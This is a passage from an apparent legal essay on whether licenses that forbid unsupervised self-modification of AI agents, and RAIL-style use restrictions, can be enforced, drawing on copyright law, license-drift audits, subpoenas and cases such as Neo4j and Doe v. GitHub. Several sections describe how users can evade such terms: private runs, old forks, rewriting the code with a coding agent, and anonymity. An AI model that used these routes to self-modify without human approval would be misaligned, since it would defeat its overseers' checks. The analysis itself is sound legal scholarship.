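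In its 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist and said that a person must have controlled the expressive content of the result for the work to be protected by copyright. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control with current technology. People can still have copyright in their own edits and in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material. Applicants for registration must identify and exclude any substantial part that AI generated.

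By this standard, the edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment probably have no author, because models chose and wrote them. The researchers wrote the prompts, the starting agent and the outer loop, but that does not make them authors of the new file viewer or editor. Someone could probably copy those parts alone without infringing anyone's copyright. This is a serious weakness for a developer licensing an evolved agent, because the improvements may be the least protected part of the program.

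Requiring a person to approve each change probably wouldn't solve the problem, because reading and accepting a change is more like choosing a commissioned picture than painting one. A reviewer who substantially rewrote the code could claim copyright in the rewritten parts, but one who approved 80 changes without edits could at most claim copyright in the selection.

The effect on the original license depends on how much human-written code survives. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 lines that a person wrote, and each generation replaces a random 5% of the lines with model-written code. About half the original lines remain after 14 generations, and fewer than 2% after 80. Someone who receives only the final version might have almost no protected code. The human-written share would shrink much more slowly if the agent mostly added new tools and left the old code in place.

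The person who ran the experiment had to copy and modify the original to produce the first new generation, and a breach at that stage remains a breach even if later versions contain less of the original. The licensor would mainly have trouble enforcing the clause against people who receive later versions. If a model wrote the search tool that B added in the earlier example, C needs A's permission to use the rest of the program but doesn't need B's permission to use the tool.

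Hatta (2026) argues more broadly in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI systems can now rewrite licensed code so easily that copyleft has no effective defense, and therefore can't restrain a future system that rewrites its own training code. His main example is chardet, a Python library that detects how text is encoded. In March 2026, its maintainer used a coding agent to replace its copyleft code with a new MIT-licensed version in about five working days. A comparison tool reportedly found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. The library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite.

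Nobody had taken the dispute to court when Hatta wrote, so it shows that rewriting takes little effort but doesn't settle whether it is lawful. Courts can find infringement without line-by-line copying if the new program takes enough of the original's structure. Unlike a deliberate rewrite, software that rewrites itself starts by running the licensed program, so the licensor can complain about that initial copy. But Hatta's argument threatens any license on a small program, and most agent code is much smaller than an operating system. A user who wants to avoid a clause could have a coding agent write a substitute from a description of what the program does, then run the experiment on that.

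### A lawsuit against a university group

Suppose a US developer writes an agent by hand and publishes the code. The license allows people to modify it "provided that" a person reads and approves each change before the new version runs, and the license ends if they break this condition. A group at a private university clones the repository and runs a two-week self-improvement experiment. The agent produces 80 new versions, and nobody reads the changes until the run is over. The agent stays inside its sandbox, no one is hurt, and the group publishes a paper that names the license and includes the logs.

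Before suing for copyright infringement, the developer has to register the copyright if the work was first published in the United States. Registration costs little, but many open source developers never do it. The developer also has to own the code they are suing over. If twenty volunteers wrote parts of the agent and kept their rights, the developer can sue only over the parts the developer owns.

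The facts would be unusually easy to prove because the paper describes the experiment. The group copied the whole program, and its agent made 80 modified versions. The license permitted modification only after approval, but according to the logs, the new versions ran before any approval. On these facts, the developer has a good argument that the group broke a condition of the license, and that the condition concerns one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

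The group would argue that the term is really a covenant about supervision. This argument is weaker than the one Blizzard's opponents made, because the license has the words that Blizzard's terms lacked and the group modified the code. The group would also argue that it owns its copy and that section 117 covers the changes. The outcome would depend on whether the court treats the duty to pass on the restrictions as a significant limit on transfer, and on how far it extends *Krause*.

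The group's best defense may be fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market. The group did nonprofit research on largely functional code that the developer gives away. The developer would answer that the group took the entire program and could have done its research lawfully by reading the 80 changes as the agent made them. That answer is less persuasive if the experiment was designed to find out what happens when nobody reviews the changes. Fair use depends heavily on the facts, so the outcome would be uncertain.

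A public university would also have state immunity as a defense. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed that immunity for copyright lawsuits. The developer could still ask a court to order university officials to stop an ongoing violation, but probably couldn't recover damages from the university.

The developer could sue for breach of contract. The paper mentions the license, which suggests that the group knew the terms. The group could still argue that it read them only after the run, or that federal law preempts a promise about modifying code. Even if the developer overcame both arguments, it would recover little, since the experiment cost it nothing.

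The developer's actual losses are close to zero and the group made no profit, so any sizable award would have to come from statutory damages. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The 80 versions don't increase the amount, because the group infringed only one original work. Statutory damages and attorneys' fees are unavailable if the developer registered the code after the run began and more than three months after publishing it. Courts must also waive statutory damages if a nonprofit university or its staff did the copying and reasonably believed it was fair use. The developer's legal fees could easily exceed the award.

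A court can issue an injunction ordering the group to stop using the code and may order it to destroy its copies. But the run took two weeks and the developer learned about it from a paper months later, so an injunction would come too late to stop that run, though it would prevent a second. Even if the developer had heard about the run on its second day, they would have had less than two weeks to register the code, find a lawyer and convince a judge that irreparable harm was likely. The developer may believe that runaway self-improvement is dangerous, but the judge would ask for evidence about this particular sandboxed run.

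A lawsuit would therefore be a poor way to stop the experiment. The developer would probably write to the group instead, saying that the license has ended and asking it to stop, delete its copies and report the breach in its paper. A university has good reasons to comply, since a dispute could delay publication and involve its lawyers, and switching to an MIT-licensed agent would be easy. The end of the license also strengthens the developer's position on any later run, because the group would no longer have permission to copy the code for any purpose. Unless section 117 protected the group, the distinction between conditions and covenants would then matter much less.

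### European law

The same group at a German university would face a somewhat stronger claim. Like US law, the EU's Software Directive gives a program's author the exclusive right to alter it, and the directive also covers running a program where this requires copying it. Its counterpart to section 117 protects any "lawful acquirer" who uses the program for its intended purpose, but contract terms can narrow that exception, and a clause against unsupervised self-modification would be one such term. A contract can't remove some rights, including the right to observe, study and test a program to learn the ideas behind it. That right would help a researcher examine the agent, but it doesn't obviously cover making 80 new versions.

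The distinction between conditions and covenants matters less in the EU. In *IT Development v. Free Mobile* (2019), a software company claimed that a French telephone operator had breached its license by modifying the program's source code. French courts had debated whether such claims were for breach of contract or infringement. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a breach is an infringement of intellectual property rights under the EU's enforcement rules. National law may still classify the claim as contractual, but the copyright owner must get the protection those rules guarantee. The decision concerned modification, so it gives less support to a clause about how people use an unmodified agent.

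In Germany, the developer wouldn't have to register the code first, and no federal preemption doctrine could defeat a contract claim. German courts review standard terms, even between businesses, and can strike out surprising or unclear ones, which would be a problem for the vaguer behavioral-use clauses. Code that a model wrote is no better protected than in the United States, because the Software Directive protects only a program that is its author's own intellectual creation.

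Europe has no equivalent of US statutory damages. Courts often base compensation on the license fee the infringer should have paid, and the fee for free software is zero. An appeals court in Hamm, Germany, reached that result in 2017 in a case about GPL-licensed software. The developer could probably get an order forbidding further unsupervised runs, backed by fines, but little or no money for the past run.

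## Do the terms bind people who fork the code or stay anonymous?

The university group in the last example copied the restricted version of the agent and described its run in a signed paper. Many users' situations will be different. Some will have a copy that the author released earlier under permissive terms, or one that lost its license file before it reached them. Others will never tell anyone they ran the code.

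### Copies from before the license changed

An author can put a new license on a program at any time, but the new terms don't cancel permission the author has already given. Apache 2.0 grants permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Someone who obtained a version under it can keep running, modifying and distributing that version, and people who download it from them get the same permission. The MIT license doesn't mention revocation, but if an author tried to withdraw it, courts would tend to protect people who had relied on it when they built on the code.

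Forks keep the old version easy to find. On GitHub, a fork is a separate copy in another user's account, and a public fork survives if the author deletes the original. GitHub's terms of service let any user fork a public repository within the site, whatever its license. The author's own repository usually also contains the old version, because Git stores earlier versions of the files, including the license file.

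Sakana AI's automated research system went through such a change. On December 3, 2024, the index Ecosyste.ms recorded *The AI Scientist* under Apache 2.0, with 1,167 forks. By April 15, 2026, Star History's *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist* (2026), a page that tracks the repository's popularity, listed the license as "NOASSERTION", a code for terms that software can't match to a standard license. In May 2026 a catalogue entry, *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* (2026), listed an "Other" license not approved by the OSI, with advice to check the terms before reusing the code. The change therefore happened between December 2024 and April 2026, and the Apache 2.0 listing describes the first version before it.

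Any narrower date would be a guess. The developers wrote in March 2026 that both versions were under Apache 2.0, so the first version's license may have changed only weeks before Star History's snapshot. But their statement may already have been out of date when it appeared.

Older copies of *The AI Scientist* are still public, and they don't change when Sakana AI edits its own repository. One fork, in the account of GitHub user ants17, has a README with no license section. Socket's *ai4s* listing describes another copy, a package that somebody uploaded to npm, a registry mainly for JavaScript code, and last updated on July 1, 2025. The package also has an older README, and the listing shows no license. The fork's README names six templates contributed by outsiders and the package's README names seven, so the copies date from different times.

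Someone can combine a 2024 copy, on 2024 terms, with a model from 2026, since according to both READMEs users can add a new model by editing a single file. The newer license matters only to people who want something Sakana AI added after the license changed. For the first version that may not be much, since the company has moved on to a successor and Star History counted no updates to the code in the week of its snapshot.

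Someone who downloads the current version and uses only files that haven't changed since 2024 could also argue that Apache 2.0 still covers those files. The licensor would have to show that the user took something newer.

Users often can't tell which terms apply to the copy they have. In *License changed and past agreement* on Hugging Face, the user sususu asked a model's developers to confirm that a new license didn't affect earlier downloads. The user had found no way to identify the license except by the model file's timestamp, and suggested that developers release a new version when they change the terms. This is good advice for agent code too, because a version number in the license file would let both sides show later which terms the user had accepted.

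Mirrors can add confusion by listing a different license. SourceForge's *The AI Scientist-v2* (2026), a mirror of the second version registered on March 27, 2026, labels it "MIT License", which matches neither Apache 2.0 nor the custom license. The label gives users no rights by itself, because only the copyright owner can grant them. But a user who relied on it could credibly say they never agreed to a restriction.

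### Copies that lose the license

In the earlier example of A, B and C, B could delete the license file from A's agent before publishing it. If C then downloads B's version, C has no contract with A, because C had no chance to see the terms. C has no permission to copy A's part of the code either, since B had no right to grant any. Under US law, C infringes A's copyright even in good faith, although a court may reduce statutory damages to $200 if C had no reason to suspect infringement. In practice, A would write to C, who could either accept the terms A offers everyone or stop using the code.

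B is in a worse position. US copyright law forbids people to remove "copyright management information", which includes the terms for using a work, if they know or should know that this will enable or hide infringement. Statutory damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. But A would have to prove what B knew, which is difficult if B copied one useful file and forgot about the license.

Researchers call this loss or replacement of terms "license drift." Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it for AI models in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*.

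1. They collected the license labels of 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes.
2. They searched GitHub for Python files that mention one of these models by name.
3. They parsed the files to check that the code really loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories that use 6,999 models.
4. They ran a license scanner on each repository and sorted all the licenses into categories. One category, machine-learning licenses, consists largely of licenses with use restrictions.
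5. They compared the categories on both sides of each link between a model and a repository.

| License on the model | Links where the repository has the same kind of license |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
| Noncommercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning license | 0.4% |

By this measure, 99.6% of the links dropped the machine-learning license. Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links (35.5%). In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning license and the repository had a permissive one. All other kinds of conflict together affected about 5% of the links.

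The 99.6% figure overstates how often people break a license. A typical repository in the sample contains a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, which still displays the original license. The repository's MIT license covers its own code, and its developer hasn't redistributed the model. The researchers counted a conflict because, on their reading, machine-learning licenses require applications to include the original terms even if the application's own code has a different license. That reading is right for a company that distributes the weights or offers the model as a hosted service, but doubtful for a script that only names the model. Only 3.2% of the same links conflict under the compatibility table behind the European Commission's licensing tool, though that table has no rules for machine-learning licenses.

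The figure is better evidence of what users see. Someone who installs one of these applications finds a permissive license in the repository and usually no mention of the model's restrictions, even though the flow-down clause is supposed to prevent this.

A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether the license text was present. It traced 124,278 chains that lead from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. Where all three were labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, it used a scanner to look for at least 90% of the license's wording. Of 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the text. Even among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations, only seven included both the license text and a copyright notice.

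The researchers also checked whether applications preserved the copyright notices of the rare models that had both. Applications preserved the notice in 121 of 2,104 links between such a model and an application, or 5.75%. Of the applications, 6.38% preserved a notice from at least one of the models or datasets they depended on.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that when the license text is missing, reuse may fall outside the license and leave users without permission. This is probably too strict for MIT or Apache 2.0, because a developer who selects "MIT" from a menu clearly means to give permission, and anyone can look up the standard wording. A missing text is a bigger problem for use-restricted licenses. The label "openrail" on Hugging Face covers several licenses that forbid different things, so a user with only the label can't know which uses are forbidden. The audit didn't cover use-restricted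 licenses, and it would be useful to know whether their texts are preserved more often.

Neither study examined forks of agent code, which probably keep their licenses more often. Git copies the license file with everything else, so a full fork keeps it unless somebody removes it. In the 2026 audit, 91.9% of the permissively labeled applications on GitHub included the full license text. That figure overstates the rate on GitHub because the researchers identified an application's license from those same files, so the sample excluded repositories without any license. Across all the applications they traced, 39.8% had no dedicated license file. An agent's restrictions are more likely to be lost when a developer copies one of its tools into another project.

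### What a private run leaves behind

Cloning a public repository takes one command and requires no account. GitHub shows the repository's owner how many people cloned it in the past two weeks, but not who they were. People who download the code from a mirror don't appear in that count. The agent then runs on the user's machine and sends the licensor nothing unless the developer built in reporting, which the user could delete.

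The licensor usually learns about a run only if the user publishes something, such as a paper, a blog post, an improved agent or a service that others can use. A licensor could search GitHub for distinctive function names or prompts, much as Jewitt and colleagues did with model names. This would find public copies, including forks that have lost their license. But a public fork that keeps its license breaks no terms, even if its owner runs forbidden experiments on a private copy.

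An employee could report the run, or an accident could lead to an investigation. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's provider probably has a payment card on file, which identifies the user better than anything a code-hosting site stores. But the provider has little reason to report a customer to a stranger.

Publishing code doesn't always reveal the publisher's real name. Git attaches a name and email address to every change, but users type these in themselves and can invent them. A GitHub account may show only a nickname.

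### How a licensor can find the name behind an account

A US copyright owner has two main ways to make a platform identify a user, and both require something that points to a particular account.

The quicker way is a subpoena under section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, part of the DMCA, which the owner can get without first filing a lawsuit. The owner gives the clerk of a federal court a copy of a takedown notice that identifies the infringing material, the proposed subpoena, and a sworn declaration that the owner wants the name only to protect a copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk signs the subpoena and the platform has to hand over the identifying information it has.

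In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in a dispute between the recording industry and Verizon that the section 512(h) procedure applies to companies that store the infringing material, not to an internet provider that only carries the traffic. It therefore works against a site that hosts an unlawful copy, but not for a copy on the user's own disk. The procedure also covers only copyright infringement. A licensor who objects that someone used the agent to predict crimes probably has only a contract claim, and so can't use it.

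The user can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena without revealing who they are. In 2022 a federal judge in California canceled one for an anonymous Twitter user who had posted photographs to criticize a businessman. The judge considered the posts fair use and the user's anonymity worth protecting. Someone who posted a modified agent as part of a safety study could make a similar argument.

The second way is to sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform before the case properly begins. Many federal courts weigh five things before they agree:

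- whether the owner has presented concrete evidence of each element of the claim
- how specific the request is
- whether the owner could get the name in another way
- how much the owner needs the name to continue the case
- how much privacy the user could reasonably expect

The first of these is the main obstacle for a licensor who only suspects a private run. A contract claim is also hard to bring in federal court, because a dispute between citizens of different states normally has to involve more than $75,000. Breaking the terms of free code rarely costs the licensor anywhere near that much, so the licensor would have to sue in state court, where the rules on identifying anonymous defendants vary by state.

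A successful subpoena may produce only an email address and a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The licensor then needs a second subpoena, issued in a lawsuit, to learn which household or company had an IP address, and the internet provider may have deleted its records by then. The Ninth Circuit held in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a case about a film downloaded over an adult care home's shared internet connection, that even a subscriber's name isn't enough on its own to support an infringement claim. The licensor will probably never find a user who signed up with a throwaway email address through a privacy service.

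The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, also generally prevents a licensor in a civil lawsuit from using these subpoenas to get the contents of a customer's private files from a hosting company, although the company may disclose who the customer is. The logs of a self-improvement run in a private repository would have to come from the user.

If the unlawful copy is public, the licensor may learn more from a takedown notice than from a subpoena. The site removes the copy, and to get it back the user has to send a counter-notice with their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The site then restores the copy within about two weeks unless the owner sues. Most anonymous users would rather lose the public copy than identify themselves. In that case, the licensor has stopped that one publication without learning who was behind it, and the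 user still has the code.

### Users abroad and code with many owners

Nearly every country protects foreign software under the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, so a licensor in the United States has rights against a user in Brazil or Japan. But US copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying that happens entirely abroad, so the licensor would have to rely on the law of the country where the code ran and probably hire a lawyer there. No treaty makes other countries enforce a US copyright judgment. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments excludes intellectual property, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

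The terms' practical effect depends on the user. The German university in the previous section has an address, assets and a nearby court that could order it to stop. An anonymous user on a foreign code-hosting site may be entirely beyond legal reach, because a US subpoena has no direct force against a company with no presence in the United States.

In the United States, only someone who owns an exclusive right in code can bring an infringement claim over it. Many projects ask contributors to sign an agreement, but these agreements commonly give the project only a nonexclusive license. The project can then change the terms for everyone's code, but it can't sue over code that the contributors still own.

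The first version of *The AI Scientist* shows how quickly ownership of code can spread. In its README, Sakana AI invites outsiders to submit templates and says that its own three templates rely heavily on code from other projects. If someone broke a restriction while running a contributed template, Sakana AI could probably bring a claim over its main program, but the contributor might be the only one with a claim over the template.

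A copyright claim can fail if the plaintiff can't prove which lines of code are his. Christoph Hellwig, a developer of the Linux kernel, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg for violating the GPL. The court dismissed the claim in 2016 because he hadn't shown exactly which of his code VMware used, and he lost his appeal in 2019. He failed even though he had written a substantial amount of code over many years, in a project that records who changed every line. If an agent keeps rewriting its own files, its authors would find this even harder to prove.

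Co-authors can also undermine a restriction. A US court can treat an agent as a joint work only if its authors intended to merge their contributions into one program. Each co-author could then give anyone a nonexclusive license to all of it without asking the others. For example, one who dislikes the behavioral-use clause could let a friend use the code under the MIT license. German law requires the other authors' consent. A licensor who wants to enforce the restriction should therefore have contributors transfer their exclusive rights to one owner before merging their code, although this will deter some contributors.

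### Which breaches are worth a lawsuit

The table gives a rough answer for the three kinds of licensee, assuming a US developer of modest means and a self-improvement run that violates the license but injures nobody.

| Licensee | Would the licensor see the breach? | Could the licensor name the user? | Would a suit repay its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Rarely | Yes | Possibly, if the developer registered the copyright early |
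| University group | Often, after publication | Yes | Rarely |
| Anonymous individual | Only if they post something | Sometimes | Almost never |

A large company is easy to name and can pay a judgment, but the licensor needs evidence before suing. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and the lawyer who signs it vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry. The licensor can't sue on a hunch and then demand documents through the court to find out whether the run happened. An employee with a copy of the logs could provide the evidence needed to sue.

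With such evidence, the case could be worth bringing if the developer registered the copyright early enough to claim statutory damages and attorneys' fees, because a law firm might then take it for a share of the award. Otherwise the developer would have to pay lawyers to sue over a loss of nearly zero.

**The university group** often reports its own breach, but only after the experiment. A full lawsuit would probably cost more than it could recover, as in the previous section's example.

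Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the US Copyright Office that opened in 2022, as a cheaper option for small copyright disputes. A claim costs $100 to file and doesn't require a lawyer. The Board can award up to $30,000 in total, including up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work that the owner didn't register in time. A federal court couldn't award statutory damages for such a work. The owner must still have applied for registration before filing the claim.

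The Board has serious drawbacks for this dispute. It doesn't hear contract claims, so the licensor would need a clause that restricts copying or modification. It can't order anyone to stop unless they agree to. State universities are exempt, and a private university can opt out within 60 days, which leaves the developer to choose between an expensive lawsuit and no lawsuit. A university that received such a claim might still take the license more seriously.

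**An anonymous individual** who breaks the terms usually goes unnoticed. Suppose that one in ten such users posts something that reveals the breach, the licensor identifies half of those, and each identified user pays $7,500. The average penalty is then $375 per user, about the same as the $400 cost of testing 80 small Darwin Gödel Machine agents in 2025. These guesses are generous to the licensor because they assume it pursues and wins every case. The Board needs the respondent's name and a US address, so a licensor who has only a nickname must first go to federal court.

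The license has the most force against hobbyists who post evolved agents under their real names. They may not have the money to opt out and face a federal lawsuit, and a $7,500 claim is frightening. However, people who share their logs and welcome criticism are probably less dangerous than those who hide.

Users of any kind can also avoid the terms by having a coding model write a substitute, as the previous section explained.

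## Has a court ever tested a behavioral-use clause?

No court appears to have tested a behavioral-use clause. A web search in October 2026 for lawsuits and rulings on RAIL, OpenRAIL and similar use restrictions returned 18 results, none of which reported a case. The search did not cover court dockets, case-law databases, news archives or other languages, so a little-noticed case may exist, especially outside the United States. McDuff and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested the clauses in court.

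Four US lawsuits come close to testing such a clause, each on a different question. The status given for each is the latest found in a few similar searches and may be out of date.

### How a court would read a broad limit on use

In December 2021, the legal research company Fastcase licensed its collection of US court decisions to Alexi, a Toronto company that used software to produce legal memos. According to LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026), the contract allowed "internal research purposes" and prohibited use "for commercial purposes" or for anything "competitive with Fastcase". Alexi later added a chat service where lawyers ask questions themselves and can open the full text of cases. Fastcase sued in November 2025, alleging breach of contract, trademark infringement and misuse of trade secrets.

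Fastcase says it licensed data for a service in which customers sent in a question and Alexi's researchers wrote the answer. It argues that customers now do the research themselves, and that automation doesn't make that research internal. Alexi answers that only its own software has ever searched the data, that only the interface has changed, and that the contract doesn't contain the word "human". It also says Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold its memos, so "commercial purposes" can't mean every paid product, or the contract would have forbidden the business it was written for.

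A licensor of agent code would face the same kind of argument. A term that seems clear when a person does the work becomes unclear when software does it, as is always the case in self-improvement experiments. The sample clause in an earlier section avoids part of the problem by requiring approval from "a natural person". If it only required "review", a licensee could argue that a second AI system had reviewed the change.

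The two sides also disagree about notice. The contract let Fastcase terminate only after giving Alexi 30 days to fix a breach. Alexi says the letter it received in October 2025 didn't identify the features that Fastcase now objects to, while Fastcase says the letter described the conduct and Alexi refused to change. Alexi also says the breach was a pretext. It says the contract gave any buyer of Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's whole archive, and that the software company Clio wanted to get rid of that option when it was acquiring Fastcase's parent. Fastcase replies that its motives don't matter if Alexi breached the contract. A user of restricted agent code could face a similar dispute if a developer ignored a forbidden use for years and then enforced the clause against a competitor.

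Alexi asked the court in December 2025 to restore its access to the data. The judge refused because Alexi had not shown irreparable harm, so he did not need to consider who was likely to win (LawNext, *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data*, 2025). In June 2026, Fastcase asked for judgment on its contract claim without a trial (Fastcase, 2026). Alexi filed a similar motion, and the court scheduled a hearing on both for July 8, 2026. I found no ruling on either motion.

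A decision would help other judges interpret limits on use, and Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) suggests that the case may depend on how the court reads the contract's broad terms. It would do little to settle whether a public license binds anyone, because Alexi negotiated and signed this one. Fastcase could also stop its daily delivery of new court decisions, as it did on December 3, 2025, and Alexi had to ask a court to restore it. A developer has no similar delivery to stop once other people have copies of the code.

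The remedies may matter more than how a court interprets the clause. LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, citing Reuters, reports that Fastcase wants the court to order the destruction of trained data and model weights. If a court granted that for a breach of contract, a licensor could ask for the destruction of every agent produced by a forbidden run. Such an order would cost the user far more than any likely damages.

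### Whether a recipient can delete the restriction

The database company Neo4j used to offer its enterprise product under the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network. In May 2018 it added the Commons Clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), the clause kept people who hadn't paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services. PureThink, a consulting firm and former Neo4j partner, removed the clause, relying on the AGPL sentence that lets recipients remove "further restrictions". It promoted the result, ONgDB, as free and open source.

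The trial judge sided with Neo4j. Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes his reasoning that the AGPL's ban on further restrictions applies to "you", the licensee, and so doesn't stop the copyright owner from adding them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2022 on the ground that calling ONgDB "free and open-source" was false advertising. But Mitchell (2022) notes that the appeals court marked its decision as not for publication and not precedent. The trial court later ordered the defendants to pay about $600,000.

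The question of deletion then returned to the Ninth Circuit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends copyleft, argues in *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) that recipients may remove such terms even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed its own brief that March to correct what it considered misstatements by Neo4j about the foundation and its license. No decision turned up, but enough time has passed that the court may have ruled.

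The outcome matters to a developer who writes an agent alone and publishes it under the AGPL plus a clause against unsupervised self-modification. Anyone may delete the clause, making it useless, if the Conservancy is right and the trial judge was wrong. The developer can avoid the question by using an OpenRAIL, which gives recipients no right to remove its terms.

Neither answer would settle what happens to someone who leaves the clause in place and ignores it. Neo4j also had a commercial rival that was taking its business and advertising to its customers. A university lab that deletes a safety clause and advertises nothing would be much harder to sue for false advertising.

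### Who may sue

The Software Freedom Conservancy is the plaintiff in the case that Mitchell compared to the OpenRAIL flow-down clause. It bought a Vizio television that contained GPL-licensed software and asked for the source code, which the GPL requires distributors to provide. It considered Vizio's answers inadequate and sued in a California state court in October 2021. DLA Piper (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought every earlier US case over version 2 of the GPL, whereas the Conservancy sued as a customer.

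The Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio as a customer, so it needs a contract claim, and Vizio argued that the Copyright Act preempts such a claim. The judge rejected that argument in December 2023, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). The Conservancy says on its page about the case that it wants no money, only an order to hand over the source code. Asking for what was promised avoids having to prove a loss on free software.

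There are two theories of how a customer could hold Vizio to the license. Either the GPL's authors and Vizio made a contract partly for the customer's benefit, or Vizio made a contract directly with the customer. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reports that the judge at first leaned toward the second theory, reasoning that a contract arose when the Conservancy's systems administrator asked for the code. She tentatively rejected the first, mostly for procedural reasons. In Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), a December 23 order, she granted Vizio's motion on a side issue, ruling that the licenses don't require it to let owners reinstall modified software while the television keeps all its features. In February 2026, according to Baker Botts, she sent the case to a jury.

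PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gives August 10, 2026 as the trial's start date. I found no report of a verdict, postponement or settlement.

A win for the Conservancy would help people harmed by a forbidden use less than it might seem. The GPL promises the customer source code, and the customer in this case asked for it. A behavioral-use clause promises nothing to the person who has the software. It protects strangers, such as the neighbors whose crimes C tried to predict, who never received a copy or asked for anything. They could use only the first theory, which the judge was inclined to reject, and they would need to show that the license was meant to give them rights. The existing licenses don't mention any such rights.

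### Code that comes back without its license

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 for training the coding tools Copilot and Codex on public repositories. They say the tools sometimes reproduce pieces of that code without the authors' names or license terms.

Most of the claims in the GitHub case are gone. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists several claims that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed in May 2023, including fraud and interference with a contract. In 2024 he also dismissed the claims that the companies had violated the DMCA by stripping copyright notices, because the output wasn't identical to the programmers' code. He left in place the claim that the companies had breached open source licenses, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

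The programmers appealed on the DMCA claims, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on February 11, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the judges as unsure where to draw the line. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, thought the judges were skeptical of the programmers. The docket summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* listed the opinion as still pending in May, and no later ruling turned up.

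Of the four cases, this one has the clearest consequence for agents that edit themselves. Suppose an agent's rewriting loop drops the license header from a file while changing a third of the lines, and its operator publishes the result. If the DMCA protects notices only on identical copies, the licensor can't use it against the operator, and it would cover almost nothing that self-improving agents publish. If it also protects notices on near-copies, the licensor has the same claim that A had against B for deleting the license file.

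The surviving contract claim could also be informative, because a court would have to decide whether companies that copied public code at scale had accepted its licenses. But the dispute is over attribution, and none of the plaintiffs objects to what the companies use the code for.

### Known breaches and no lawsuit

Henderson and Lemley say that AI developers' terms are "regularly and repeatedly violated". In two instances the breach was public and serious, but the licensor didn't go to court.

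In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms for Llama forbid military use. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized, but it also played down the importance of a single outdated model. A few days later it announced an exception to the ban for US defense agencies and their contractors.

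Meta didn't sue, although the researchers had disclosed their use of the model in a published paper and Meta could afford a lawsuit. The license sends disputes to courts in California, whose judgments have no force in China, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to stop its own country's army from using a chatbot. Whatever any court decided, the researchers would still have the downloaded weights. Stallman had predicted this outcome for a state that ignores a license.

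The second case involves Stable Diffusion, whose first license forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Stability AI said he appeared to have used an earlier version that another company, Runway, had released. The prosecutors relied on federal obscenity law and didn't need the license. A civil lawsuit by a licensor would have added little to the criminal case, and it isn't obvious which of the several organizations that contributed to the model should have sued.

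Many of the worst uses on the RAIL lists are already crimes, so the lack of license suits over them is unsurprising. But most self-improvement experiments are legal, so no prosecutor would step in, and a breach would have no consequence unless the licensor acted.

### Takedown notices

Companies have acted quickly when people copied material the companies wanted to keep private. Meta released the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, under terms that banned commercial use, and within about a week someone posted the weights publicly. Meta sent copyright notices to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. One repository that GitHub took down held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves.

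Something similar happened with agent code at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included the readable source of Claude Code, its coding agent, in an npm package. Copies spread on GitHub, which took down about 8,100 repositories in response to Anthropic's notices. Many were ordinary forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. The company called the breadth of the takedown a mistake and withdrew the notices for all but one repository and 96 forks. By then, developers had published rewrites of the program in other programming languages.

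Neither episode tested a license in court. A site that receives a valid notice usually removes the material without deciding who is right, so Meta could enforce a copyright in the weights even though, by Henderson and Lemley's argument, it may not have had one. The notices also cost very little to send, and they worked because the copies were public.

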